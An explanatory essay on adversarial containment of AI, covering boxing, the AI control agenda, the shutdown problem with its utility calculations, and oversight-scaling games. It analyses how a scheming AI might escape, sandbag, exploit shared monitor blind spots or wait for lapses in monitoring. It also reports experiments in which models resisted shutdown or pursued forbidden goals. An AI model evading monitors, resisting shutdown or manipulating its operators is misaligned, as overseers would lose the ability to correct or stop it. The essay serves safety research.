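# Arguments against relying on adversarial containment of powerful AI, and the replies

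## What it means to contain a hostile AI

Adversarial containment is the practice of using a powerful AI system while assuming that it may be hostile, and relying on barriers, monitoring and restricted access to stop it from doing serious harm. These measures have to work even if the AI is actively trying to defeat them. Researchers call the study of such measures AI control. Controlled deployment means putting an AI to work under them without first establishing that its motives are good. Some safety researchers regard this as a practical protection that developers can adopt soon, while others expect it to fail when people need it most.

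Suppose a laboratory has built a coding agent, an AI system that writes, tests and runs software with little supervision. The agent finishes in hours what takes the laboratory's engineers days, and part of its work is research on the next generation of AI models. But nobody at the laboratory can tell whether the agent has the aims they tried to give it. It may have them, or it may be waiting for a chance to copy itself to a computer outside the company, or slipping small faults into the safety research it helps with. The laboratory wants the work anyway, so its engineers give the agent only the files and connections that each task requires, have people and other programs check what it produces, and keep the means to stop it. They plan these measures as if the agent were hostile, even if most of them think it probably is not.

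"Hostile" implies nothing about malice or feeling. An agent whose aims merely happen to make its developers an obstacle would count.

### Alignment, security and misuse filters

Alignment means making an AI's aims match what its developers intend, so that it does not try to cause harm. An aligned coding agent with full access to the company's servers would not misuse them. Containment leaves the agent's aims as they are and limits its ability to act on them.

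Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), describes the difference in terms of a choice. An AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better, by its own values, than its best option for staying in line. How good the rogue option looks depends partly on the AI's motives: how much it wants the power it would gain, how much it minds the methods, how much it dislikes the results of failure. It also depends on plain facts about the world, above all the probability that the attempt succeeds. Alignment works on the motives. Containment holds them fixed and works on the facts. If engineers close the one route by which the coding agent could reach an outside server, the agent may want to leave as much as before, but the plan is now worth much less to it. (Carlsmith also discusses offering an AI rewards for cooperation. That changes its options too, though it is a bargain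 and not a barrier.)

Containing a hostile AI differs from ordinary computer security in who the adversary is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, sorts the risks largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who asks the AI to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes involve no adversary. For example, an AI running a power grid may overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The paper separately classes as structural the harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault.

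Defences that work against one adversary may do little against another. A thief who wants to steal the coding agent's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, must first break into the company's network, but the agent already has an account there and a job to do. Shah and colleagues therefore borrow the idea of the untrusted insider from computer security, and treat the AI like an employee who holds valid credentials and may be working against the firm. This is their second line of defence against misalignment, after training the model to be aligned in the first place.

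Filters against misuse are easier to confuse with containment, because many of the tools are the same. DeepMind's plan includes monitoring and access restrictions for both dangerous users and a dangerous model. The two problems differ in how far the developer can rely on the model's help. If a stranger asks the coding agent to write malicious software, the agent's training to refuse is part of the protection, but the developer can't rely on that training when the agent itself is the suspect, because the training may not have worked.

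Aligning an AI does not necessarily prevent people from misusing it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI as broadly capable as a person, would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They list AI control methods among the measures that would help. Misalignment and misuse can also combine, as when a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help steal its weights, an example given by Shah and colleagues.

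*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, uses "control" to mean any monitoring of a finished system and any intervention to keep its behaviour as desired. This is broader than adversarial containment because it includes many measures that assume no adversary. For example, a code review that catches an agent's careless errors is control in this sense, but it is adversarial containment only if it would also catch an agent that knew about the review and chose its errors to get past it.

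### From boxes to AI control

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished internal constraints on an AI, chiefly constraints on its values, from external constraints on its dealings with people. One external constraint he considered was a "leakproof" simulated world, where developers would build the AI and watch its behavior before deciding whether to give it access to the real world. Chalmers argued that a perfect seal would defeat its own purpose, because an AI is useless to people who cannot observe it. But observing it lets information out, and a clever enough system could shape that information to persuade its observers to release it. Developers would also have to keep information about people from getting in, and the design of the simulated world might reveal some. He concluded that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field,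 would almost certainly escape if it wanted to. He still recommended confining earlier, weaker systems so that people could study them with less risk, and both views have persisted.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, and finds considerable difficulties even in this narrower case.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the later vocabulary. Bostrom distinguished capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. *Superintelligence 13* (2014), a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists the main forms of capability control. Boxing cuts the AI's contact with the outside world, as when the laboratory takes its coding agent off the internet. Stunting makes the AI weaker, for example by withholding information.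 Tripwires are hidden tests that trigger a shutdown if the AI does something prohibited. Incentive methods set up the AI's environment so that it benefits from cooperating. In one of Bostrom's schemes, the next reward is worth almost as much as all the reward the AI can ever get, so the AI has little reason to risk losing it for a long-term plot.

Bostrom saw drawbacks in each of these. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), reports the worry that boxing makes an AI less useful, and that some sponsors and developers will not accept this. Stunting is hard to set at the right level, because an AI can overcome the handicap if it is stunted too little but is just ordinary software if it is stunted too much. Developers may lose patience with tripwires that keep halting a project, and undermine the system.

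Even if the box holds, a powerful AI that sits in it and does nothing does not settle much, because somebody less careful may build another one without a box. *Superintelligence 13* raises this problem and says that capability control, like slowing down AI research, can help in the short term while people look for something better. It also points to a more hopeful idea, which Paul Christiano and others had already sketched, that people might be able to get useful work out of an AI that is not on their side.

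Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, worked with colleagues to turn that idea into a research agenda called AI control, in papers and essays of 2023 and 2024. John Wentworth quotes their summary of it in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) before criticising it. They say that laboratories should adopt safety measures strong enough to rule out intolerable harm, even if the AIs have the wrong aims and deliberately work to defeat those measures. They add that laboratories could meet this standard for the first really useful AIs without any fundamental research breakthrough. This claim is much more confident than the ones earlier writers made about boxes, and it is possible only because it concerns weaker AIs.

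The programme also distinguishes trusted from untrusted labour, and Carlsmith adopts the distinction. Labour is trusted if developers can assume that its source is not secretly working against them. This includes work by people and by AI models too weak to plot effectively, such as Carlsmith's example, GPT-4 (2023). A second copy of the coding agent is untrusted because it is probably hostile if the original is, so the laboratory cannot simply use one to guard the other.

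### The limits its advocates set

Wentworth names two restrictions on the programme, and Shlegeris, replying to him, accepted the account as a reasonable statement of its main limitations.

Control research deals with intentional subversion, and mainly with scheming, in which an AI hides its aims from its overseers while working against them. If the coding agent writes a faulty safety test because it misunderstood the problem, that may do great damage, but control research does not set out to prevent it. Shlegeris notes that control measures would also catch some other failures. He counts getting good research out of a scheming AI as a control problem, but not the general problem of getting it out of an AI that isn't scheming. By his own account, he and his colleagues had until then mostly studied how to stop a scheming AI from causing a sudden catastrophe, because that is technically simpler.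 Engineers might be able to show that the agent cannot escape and still have no good way to tell whether it is doing its best on the safety research.

The programme is also limited to early transformative AI, meaning the first AI able to speed up research greatly, which would be roughly at human level. It is not guaranteed to contain a superintelligence. Shlegeris thinks the techniques would probably also reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, but he concedes that the phrase is vague, so the upper limit is unclear.

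Other supporters of containment set about the same limit on its use. Shah and colleagues plan for systems that match or exceed the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work. They assume that general capabilities will grow roughly continuously, without sudden jumps, as developers add computing power and research effort, so developers can test their measures on each generation of systems before they meet the next. Carlsmith, too, thinks restrictions on an AI's options are most promising for systems short of superintelligence, and that developers will probably also need a mature science of shaping an AI's motives by the time they build a full superintelligence. Shlegeris says that AI control "isn't a complete game plan". The argument that containment would fail against a vastly superior mind therefore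 contradicts little of what these supporters say. It counts against them only if developers keep relying on containment past the level of capability it was designed for, or if AI reaches that level before anyone notices.

### Why deploy an AI that nobody trusts?

One alternative to containment is to leave the coding agent switched off until someone can show that its motives are good, but advocates of containment doubt that anyone will be able to show this in time. Good behaviour is weak evidence of good motives, because an agent that doesn't share the laboratory's aims may act as if it did when it knows it is being watched. Tests of ability have a similar weakness, since an AI can deliberately do badly on them. Engineers also cannot simply inspect what an AI is thinking, and Carlsmith lists this opacity among the main obstacles both to shaping an AI's motives and to restricting its options.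 Training against bad behaviour can make matters worse. Shah and colleagues caution that if developers use a monitor's alarms as a training signal, the model may learn to hide the behaviour that set them off instead of giving it up.

Time may also be short. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They concede that some other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees, but they doubt those will be ready in time and prefer measures that developers can quickly add to existing systems.

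Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are too weak to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place, but strong enough to radically improve humanity's competence. The most valuable use of such systems may be safety research. If the coding agent could help solve alignment for its successors, keeping it idle would forgo safety benefits as well as financial ones.

Competition gives a laboratory more to lose by shelving its agent, because it has no assurance that its rivals will shelve theirs. Shah and colleagues warn of a possible race to the bottom on safety. Much of the case for controlled deployment rests on this point, which concerns institutions more than machines. A laboratory would have far less reason to use an agent it distrusts if all the leading developers could agree to wait. Without such an agreement, its realistic choice may be whether to use the agent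 with containment or simply trust it.

### The objections

Critics have attacked this reasoning at several places:

- A safe design should not depend on winning a contest against the system it contains.
- Weaker guards cannot reliably hold a more capable opponent.
- Nobody can prove that containment will work, and tests may not reveal what a determined AI would do.
- Most of the danger lies elsewhere, in later and stronger AI and in failures that involve no scheming, as Wentworth argues.
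- Containment may hide early warnings and so make later failures worse.
- Forcing work from unwilling AI systems may wrong them, or turn them against their developers.
- Developers may spend the time they gain on building stronger AI, and not on making it safe.

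## The argument that a safe design should not depend on winning a contest

The first objection predates the research programme it now applies to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early version of the argument in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He complained that people plan for AI as they would for a human who might rebel, piling up safeguards against events that could only happen long after the AI had started to go wrong, when he thought its developers would already have lost. He later turned the complaint into a design rule, the non-adversarial principle. According to *Non-adversarial principle*, an undated entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which he contributed, developers should design an AGI so that it never comes into conflict with the people operating it.

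### Why the search should not run at all

The argument treats an AI as something that searches for strategies. An AI with the task of fetching coffee looks through possible courses of action for one that ends with the coffee fetched. The argument then has five steps:

1. A capable AI searches a very wide range of strategies for ones that serve its goals.
2. If developers rely on barriers to stop a hostile AI, their plan is that the AI looks for a way past the barriers and finds none.
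3. That plan succeeds only if the designers have blocked every class of strategy the AI might consider, including classes that never occurred to them.
4. When the AI's search is stronger or stranger than the designers' own thinking, they cannot know that they have done so.
5. Designers should therefore build an AI that does not look for a way past them in the first place.

Arbital gives the example of developers who disconnect an AI's computers to keep it off the internet. If this is their only safeguard, they are running a search for a way online and relying on it to fail. They can close every route they think of, but the AI may find one they missed.

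Another part of the argument applies even if the barrier holds. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that programmers have already made a mistake if they set a computer searching for something that would harm them, even if they are sure the search will fail. The paper compares this to adding a cooler to counteract the heater in a toaster that burns bread, instead of redesigning the toaster.

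The fourth step depends on how capable the AI is. It is weak when applied to a coding agent that is plainly less capable than the engineers around it, and Arbital states the principle only for "sufficiently advanced" AI. The fifth step needs a further assumption. Developers who can't be sure that a barrier will hold are taking a risk, but whether they should refuse it depends on what else they could do. The principle assumes that they could instead build an AI with no interest in getting out.

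### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways of getting good results from an advanced AI. Suppose the laboratory's coding agent suddenly gains full access to the internet. If its developers have successfully directed it, it uses the internet well, because it wants good outcomes and understands which actions lead to them. If they have limited it, it does nothing with the access, because nobody has approved the internet as something for it to think about or act on. If they have only opposed it, they are now in danger, because they were relying on it not having internet access.

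A limit, in Arbital's terms, is a feature of the agent's own thinking, but it is easy to confuse with restricted access. If engineers give the coding agent only the files that a task requires, and the agent would have misused the others, they are opposing it rather than limiting it. It is hard to see how to limit a coding agent in this sense, since its job is to think about computers, possibly including the ones it runs on.

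Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, proposes a test of whether a design depends on opposing the AI. Developers should ask what the AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would do something terrible, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the situation. He compares this to a space agency learning that a rare alignment of planets would crash its software and blow up a rocket. The engineers would fix the software even if no such alignment were due for a century.

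Yudkowsky argues that a safety case should not depend on guesses about what an AI cannot know or do, though he does not expect an AI to become omnipotent. For example, programmers might plan to watch for sudden gains in an AI's abilities and press a pause button if they see one. This assumes that no gain will come faster than they can react. A design that avoids this assumption would have the AI itself notice the new ability and pause until someone approves its use. He also prefers lists of permitted plans to lists of forbidden ones, because a list of permitted plans excludes unfamiliar options until someone has reviewed them.

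Every plan for containing a hostile AI fails this test, because a hostile AI with unlimited power would do harm. The test therefore can't be used to distinguish good containment schemes from bad ones. It rules out containment as the main plan but doesn't settle how useful containment might be as a backup.

Yudkowsky still wants containment as a backup. Arbital compares it to the concrete shell that engineers put around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts. They don't run the plant expecting a meltdown that the shell will contain. Similarly, Arbital advises developers to keep an AI off the internet while they are building it, even if they believe the design is safe. But if the AI ever tried to get out, they should be very surprised and look for the assumption that had failed.

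Arbital's *Niceness is the first line of defense* recommends designing the AI as if there were no barriers, so that they don't distract from the question of what it wants. Yudkowsky adds that once developers have a design that should stay harmless without barriers, they should assume it has failed and put up barriers that would prevent total catastrophe, as long as the AI's powers are realistic. This is close to how AI control researchers work. Under this principle they can build any barrier they like, as long as the plan doesn't depend on it working.

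### The shutdown button

The shutdown button illustrates this principle and why it is hard to satisfy. Arbital's *Shutdown problem* describes the task as creating an advanced AI that suspends itself safely when someone presses a button, and that doesn't object to the button or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Guarding the button would still pit people against the AI, so the principle requires an AI that is content to have the button there. This is difficult because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay on. An AI meant to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it is off.

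Simple repairs tend to move this reason somewhere else. Arbital goes through several:

- Developers make the AI want the button to exist. It then has reason to keep the button and to make sure that nobody presses it.
- They make it want the button pressed whenever its operators want that. It now has reason to influence the operators so that they never do.
- They make it want to shut down after a press. It can shut down and leave another program behind to fetch the coffee.
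- They try to build an AI that never thinks about the button. But the button is part of the world, so an AI that is good at explaining what it observes will tend to work out that it is there.

Penalties do not help much either. Soares and colleagues consider an AI that loses points for deceiving people or blocking the button. It still has the same reason to influence its programmers, and therefore to look for unusual ways that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover.

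They also model the problem mathematically. The AI acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. If the button isn't pressed, the AI scores the result by its ordinary goal. If it is pressed, the AI scores points for shutting down, and the designers have to choose how many points that is worth.

Suppose the AI's work is worth 10 points if it keeps running, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone presses the button. The AI can interfere to bring that chance down to 10 per cent or up to 90 per cent, but the effort lowers the value of its work to 9. These made-up numbers give the following expected scores:

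| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If shutting down is worth too little, the AI does best by preventing the press. If it is worth too much, the AI does best by causing one, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do this by behaving badly on purpose. In general, preventing a press pays whenever

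δ × (v − c) > p × χ

where δ is the increase in the AI's chance of staying on, v is the value of its work after interfering, c is the value of shutting down, p is the chance that it would have stayed on anyway, and χ is the cost of interfering.

The middle row of the table looks like a solution, but it won't stay balanced. If the AI's work starts to go unusually well, running is worth more than shutting down and the reason to block the button comes back. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a variation on a technique by one of their number, Stuart Armstrong, which adjusts the reward for shutdown to keep the two equal. After a press, the AI receives its shutdown score plus a correction:

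f(a) = E[ordinary score | no press, a] − E[shutdown score | press, a]

Here a is the AI's earlier action and E is the average it expects. The correction adds the utility the AI would have expected if nobody had pressed the button and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The AI then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility just to change the odds of a press.

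This correction also fails, because an AI that has it plans as if nobody will ever press the button and so makes no effort to keep the button working. If it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the shutdown command would hinder its goal even slightly, it leaves that feature out. Yudkowsky (2017) runs into a similar difficulty in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*. He suggests that developers aim for an AI that leaves safety measures alone, which is easier than building one that is enthusiastic about them. But he concedes that an AI that rewrites its own code needs some positive reason to keep a safety feature, or it will tend to drop the feature from the next version.

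In the other failure, the AI scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it just watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the AI's expected score given no press is 10. The correction gives it the same 10 when the arm presses the button, so it builds the arm. With higher stakes, an AI that reasoned this way might do something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that people would shut it down.

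Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, passes the same behaviour on to any agents it builds, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal. They knew of no design that met all five requirements. Later work generalizes the difficulty. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. According to one, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the shutdown button later. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across the class of problems it considers.

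*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes one solution, a method for altering any goal so that it meets four of the requirements, with an extension for the one about new agents. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggests giving the AI shutdown as its goal, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped control. Such an AI might also manipulate people into pressing the button, though Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The Shutdown Problem* suggests making instruction-following the AI's main goal, so that an order to stop would not conflict with anything.

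In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems prove less than people suppose. An AI may have many goals, which could include some respect for human wishes. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would be dangerous. He compares this to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting found in the street but drops it when told to. Thorstad also warns that some solutions sacrifice too much performance. One approach trains an AI to have no preference between running for a long time and a short time, and he shows that there is no limit to how much performance such an AI can lose on tasks where running longer would help.

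Experiments give his view some support. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all released in 2025, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. After an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A stronger instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how or why to shut down.

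This suggests that developers can direct current models fairly well with clear instructions, at least when the models have nothing at stake except unfinished maths. It is much weaker evidence of how an AI with a strong reason to stay on would behave. Test results may also make a model look better than it is if it has seen the test before, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) cautions that fixed shutdown scenarios can leak into training data. Arbital calls implementing the non-adversarial principle "a major open problem", which still seems fair despite the newer proposals.

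### When nobody can check the motives

The main reply to Yudkowsky starts from this open problem. Suppose the laboratory takes his advice and tries to build a coding agent that doesn't want to get out. Its engineers have no reliable way to tell whether they succeeded. If they failed, a plan that relies only on the agent's good motives gives them no protection. Barriers still offer some, because they don't depend on what the agent wants.

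The way developers make AI today strengthens this reply. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would write a program that wants to hurt them when they could write different code. The question has force when programmers write an AI's aims line by line. But Thornley describes deep learning, the method behind the most capable systems, as an enormous automated process of trial and error, and says that even the engineers overseeing it have little idea what goes on inside the result. They can train another model, but then they have to ask whether that one wants to hurt them.

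Yudkowsky keeps barriers as a fallback, and Soares and colleagues think that failing to produce agents that accept correction is enough reason to give up on a project. So their answer to an AI whose motives nobody can check is to leave it off. This position is consistent, but it works only if other developers do the same, and the case for controlled deployment assumes that they won't.

In 2001 Yudkowsky also argued that barriers need not create a conflict. A friendly AI would see that a hardware fault or programming error could make it unfriendly by its own standards, so it should agree that safeguards are necessary and even help to build them. If he is right, developers lose little by containing an AI that turns out to be well-meaning. But an AI's agreement would not prove that it is friendly, because a scheming AI could also offer to help.

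Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers need both alignment and controllability because they are different properties. Alignment shapes what an AI system does by default. They define controllability, which they call a "last line of defense", as people's ability to stop, override, redirect or restrict the system when its default behaviour isn't good enough. A common objection is that a well-aligned AI would defer to people, so better alignment will eventually make it controllable. Li and colleagues reply that a model can behave well in ordinary use and still fail to obey a stop signal in the middle of a long task.

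In their own tests, AI agents often kept pursuing a forbidden goal despite an explicit restriction, sometimes after acknowledging it. This is good evidence that current alignment training does not produce reliable obedience, but weaker evidence for adversarial containment. The researchers wrote the harmful goals into the tasks, so they were testing something closer to misuse than to scheming. The add-on safeguards they tried made only a small difference, and the better system they propose is still only a design. Part of what they call controllability is also the AI's willingness to give way, which Yudkowsky would count as direction.

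### How much disagreement is left

The two sides now have nearly the same stated plan. Shah and colleagues, like Yudkowsky, put training first and barriers second, and both sides design the barriers on the assumption that training has failed.

The two sides still differ over when to switch the AI on. Nobody would start a reactor whose core might well melt just because it had a good containment shell. Controlled deployment seems to take the same kind of risk, because it doesn't wait for proof that the AI has good motives. Its defenders can answer that most of the laboratory's engineers think the coding agent is probably not hostile, and assume the worst only when they plan the barriers. In that case the barriers are much more like the reactor's shell, since the engineers don't expect to need them.

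That answer stops working if the laboratory catches its agent trying to escape. Under the non-adversarial principle, the attempt means the design has already failed, and the engineers should stop and find out why. Some supporters of control, however, hope to get useful work even from an AI they know is not on their side. The two positions are incompatible here, and accepting barriers as a second line does not reconcile them.

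The first line of defence may also not exist. If nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably accepts a shutdown button, developers who go ahead anyway will depend on their barriers more than either side would like. How dangerous that is depends on the AI. Both sides agree that barriers should not be the main protection against a superintelligence. They disagree about the systems that come before it, and the answer depends largely on how much more capable an AI can become before its guards can no longer contain it.

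## Whether a weaker defender can hold a more capable opponent

Critics argue that containment is fragile. As in Yudkowsky's argument, the laboratory has to close every route to serious harm, because its coding agent needs only one. Critics add that each new model's capabilities grow faster than defences improve, and that the guards, whether people or AI monitors, have weaknesses a clever opponent can exploit. They conclude that containment may hold for a while but will fail once the capability gap between the AI and the people and systems guarding it becomes wide enough.

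How wide a gap a well-placed defender can make up for depends on how far each of these premises is true.

### One gap in the defences

An attacker needs only one way through a single wall, but serious harm usually takes several steps. To run itself outside the company, the coding agent would have to obtain its own weights, send them out and find a computer that could run them. Guards can intervene if they notice any one of these steps, so the agent has to succeed at all of them.

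Layered defences work on the same principle. Suppose the laboratory has three layers of monitoring, and each misses 10 per cent of harmful attempts. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. But if one weakness defeats all three layers, the same attempts get past each of them, and the laboratory could miss as many as 10 per cent, in which case the second and third layers add nothing. Testing each layer separately won't show which situation the laboratory is in, because each layer catches 90 per cent either way.

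A hostile AI is more likely than accidental faults to defeat several layers of containment at once, because it might search for weaknesses the layers share. There could be many, since the same engineers may have built all the layers and the AI monitors may have learned from much the same text.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that AI guards share blind spots. In the study, language models hid faults in computer programs while other models looked for them. The paper describes one fault that only three of the guard models identified, out of the fourteen models in the study. This is a single, unusually successful example, but guards with unrelated weaknesses would rarely all miss the same thing. The researchers also asked each guard for five verdicts on a program and took the majority, which evens out random slips but can't help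 with a fault that the guard is unable to see.

The laboratory can respond by choosing layers that fail for different reasons. If it combines an AI monitor with a human reviewer and a physical limit on network access, an argument that fools the reviewer does not remove the physical limit.

### Repeated attempts

A coding agent may carry out thousands of tasks, and each may give it an opportunity to do harm. Suppose that any one attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and that nothing happens to the agent when it fails. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the agent has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

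Engels and colleagues make a similar calculation for oversight that people have to repeat at regular intervals. If each round carries a probability *p* of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. They propose measuring safety by a half-life, the number of rounds it takes for that chance to fall to one half. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the half-life is about 693 rounds.

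The result changes completely if the guards catch 90 per cent of attempts and the laboratory ends the deployment as soon as they catch one. Each attempt now has three possible outcomes. It succeeds (0.1 per cent), the guards catch it (90 per cent), or it fails unnoticed and the agent can try again (9.9 per cent). The chance that the agent succeeds before the guards catch it is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.9) ≈ 0.11 per cent

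This is barely higher than the chance of success on a single attempt. Guards who catch only 10 per cent of attempts still hold the overall chance of success to about 1 per cent, but it rises to about 9 per cent if they catch only 1 per cent of attempts.

The calculation assumes that developers stop after catching their AI, which depends on institutions. It also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An agent that expects one failure to end its chances has little reason to try at odds of 1,000 to 1. It may never try, as Carlsmith's account of AI options would predict, or it may behave well for months while waiting for a much better opportunity. A laboratory with good detection therefore has to worry less about how many opportunities the AI gets and more about the best one, such as a week when someone has misconfigured the monitoring.

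### What a good position is worth

The capability gap is harder to put into numbers, but chess ratings provide a way to think about it. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, predicts the result of a contest from the difference between two ratings:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((A − D) ÷ 400))

P is the defender's chance of winning, A is the attacker's rating and D is the defender's. As a third illustration, suppose the defender's position is worth 400 points. In a laboratory, this might reflect the fact that the defender owns the network, reads the logs and holds the off switch. Adding those 400 points to D gives these results:

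| How much stronger the attacker is | Defender's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Equal | 91% |
| 400 points | 50% |
| 800 points | 9% |

A position of fixed value can make up for a real difference in ability, but not an unlimited one. As the gap grows, the defence gets steadily worse instead of collapsing at a particular point. The table also shows how strong a laboratory's position would need to be if each loss were a catastrophe. Winning 91 per cent of contests, an excellent record in sport, would then be terrible. To win 999 contests in 1,000 against an equal, the defender's position would have to be worth about 1,200 points.

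The critics' second premise, that defences lag behind, means that A rises faster than D. But D also rises when a laboratory replaces its AI monitors with better ones. The laboratory can fully trust only models too weak to plot against it, so its best trusted monitor will always be some way behind its best model. If each generation of AI improves on the last by about the same amount, this gap may stay fairly steady. It widens if progress speeds up, or if developers find that new models can plot against them and they have no newer monitor they can trust.

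### Games between stronger and weaker models

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap grows. They took fourteen language models and had them play four games, in which an attacker tried to get past a guard:

- In Mafia, one player secretly works against five others, who try to identify it through discussion.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who acts as the guard, picks one.
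- In Backdoor Code, the attacker hides a fault in a program and the guard inspects the result.
- In Wargames, the attacker plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and the guard tries to stop it, while a third model decides what happens.

The researchers worked out each model's skill in both roles from its wins and losses. They then compared that skill with the model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. From the trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points above the original guard. Oversight could take place in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted guard for the next. Every stage has to succeed, and the estimates use the number of stages that gives the best chance of success.

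| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other three, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four results fall far short of what a laboratory would want from its main protection.

These figures are projections, since the models' ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, and no game in the study had a 400-point gap. The attackers were also ordinary models that the researchers had told to play a hostile part, and telling a story about an escape is very different from carrying one out. It is reasonable to conclude that oversight gets harder as the gap grows, but the exact percentages are little help in predicting what would happen in a real laboratory.

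The trends within each game are a better test of the claim that rising capability favours the attacker. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better guards but hardly any better as attackers. In Mafia they improved in both roles, but more as guards. Attackers gained more than guards only in Backdoor Code, and Engels and colleagues found that this was because more capable models produced more working faults, not faults that were harder to detect. So guards may gain the advantage if both sides improve together, and they lose in the projections because they are much less capable than the attackers.

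Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the guard more than the attacker. That is sensible advice, but a laboratory can't always follow it, because the form of oversight depends partly on the work. Overseeing a coding agent, for example, involves checking code, which was the one game in which extra ability helped the attacker more.

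### Chess with missing pieces

Chess offers a much larger set of unequal contests, with people on one side. The developers of the chess program Leela Chess Zero have built versions that start the game without some of their pieces, a handicap known as odds. Larry Kaufman, who helps to run these versions and is a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they had played more than a million games on the chess website Lichess by December 2025.

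According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the program plays at or above the level of a strong grandmaster when it starts without a knight. Without its queen, the most powerful piece, it performs at a rating between 2000 and 2700, depending on how much time the players have. The developers estimate that each point of material is worth about 70 Elo points. They count a queen as 9 points, or about 630 Elo. At that rate, the 400-point position in the illustration above would be roughly an extra rook and pawn.

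Even the best human players have struggled with advantages of this size. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes three matches played by Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest grandmasters. Nakamura lost 14–2 in fast games in which Leela started without a knight. He expected to do much better with an extra rook, but still lost 9.5–4.5. He drew only the match in which Leela started without its queen, which was played at an even faster speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that no player won a game with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and that some lost with scores of 90 to 92. A player with an extra rook should win easily in theory, but in practice had to play almost perfectly to win.

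According to *Search-contempt* (2025), even the best chess programs before 2023 could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when the programs gave odds by starting with a piece missing. Leela's developers then trained it against programs that imitate human play, and changed its search to look for moves people are likely to miss. One of these changes added about 150 points to its rating against people online. A missing piece became a smaller handicap because Leela had learned how people go wrong. In containment, an advantage measured against a generally capable AI could likewise shrink if the AI can study its guards.

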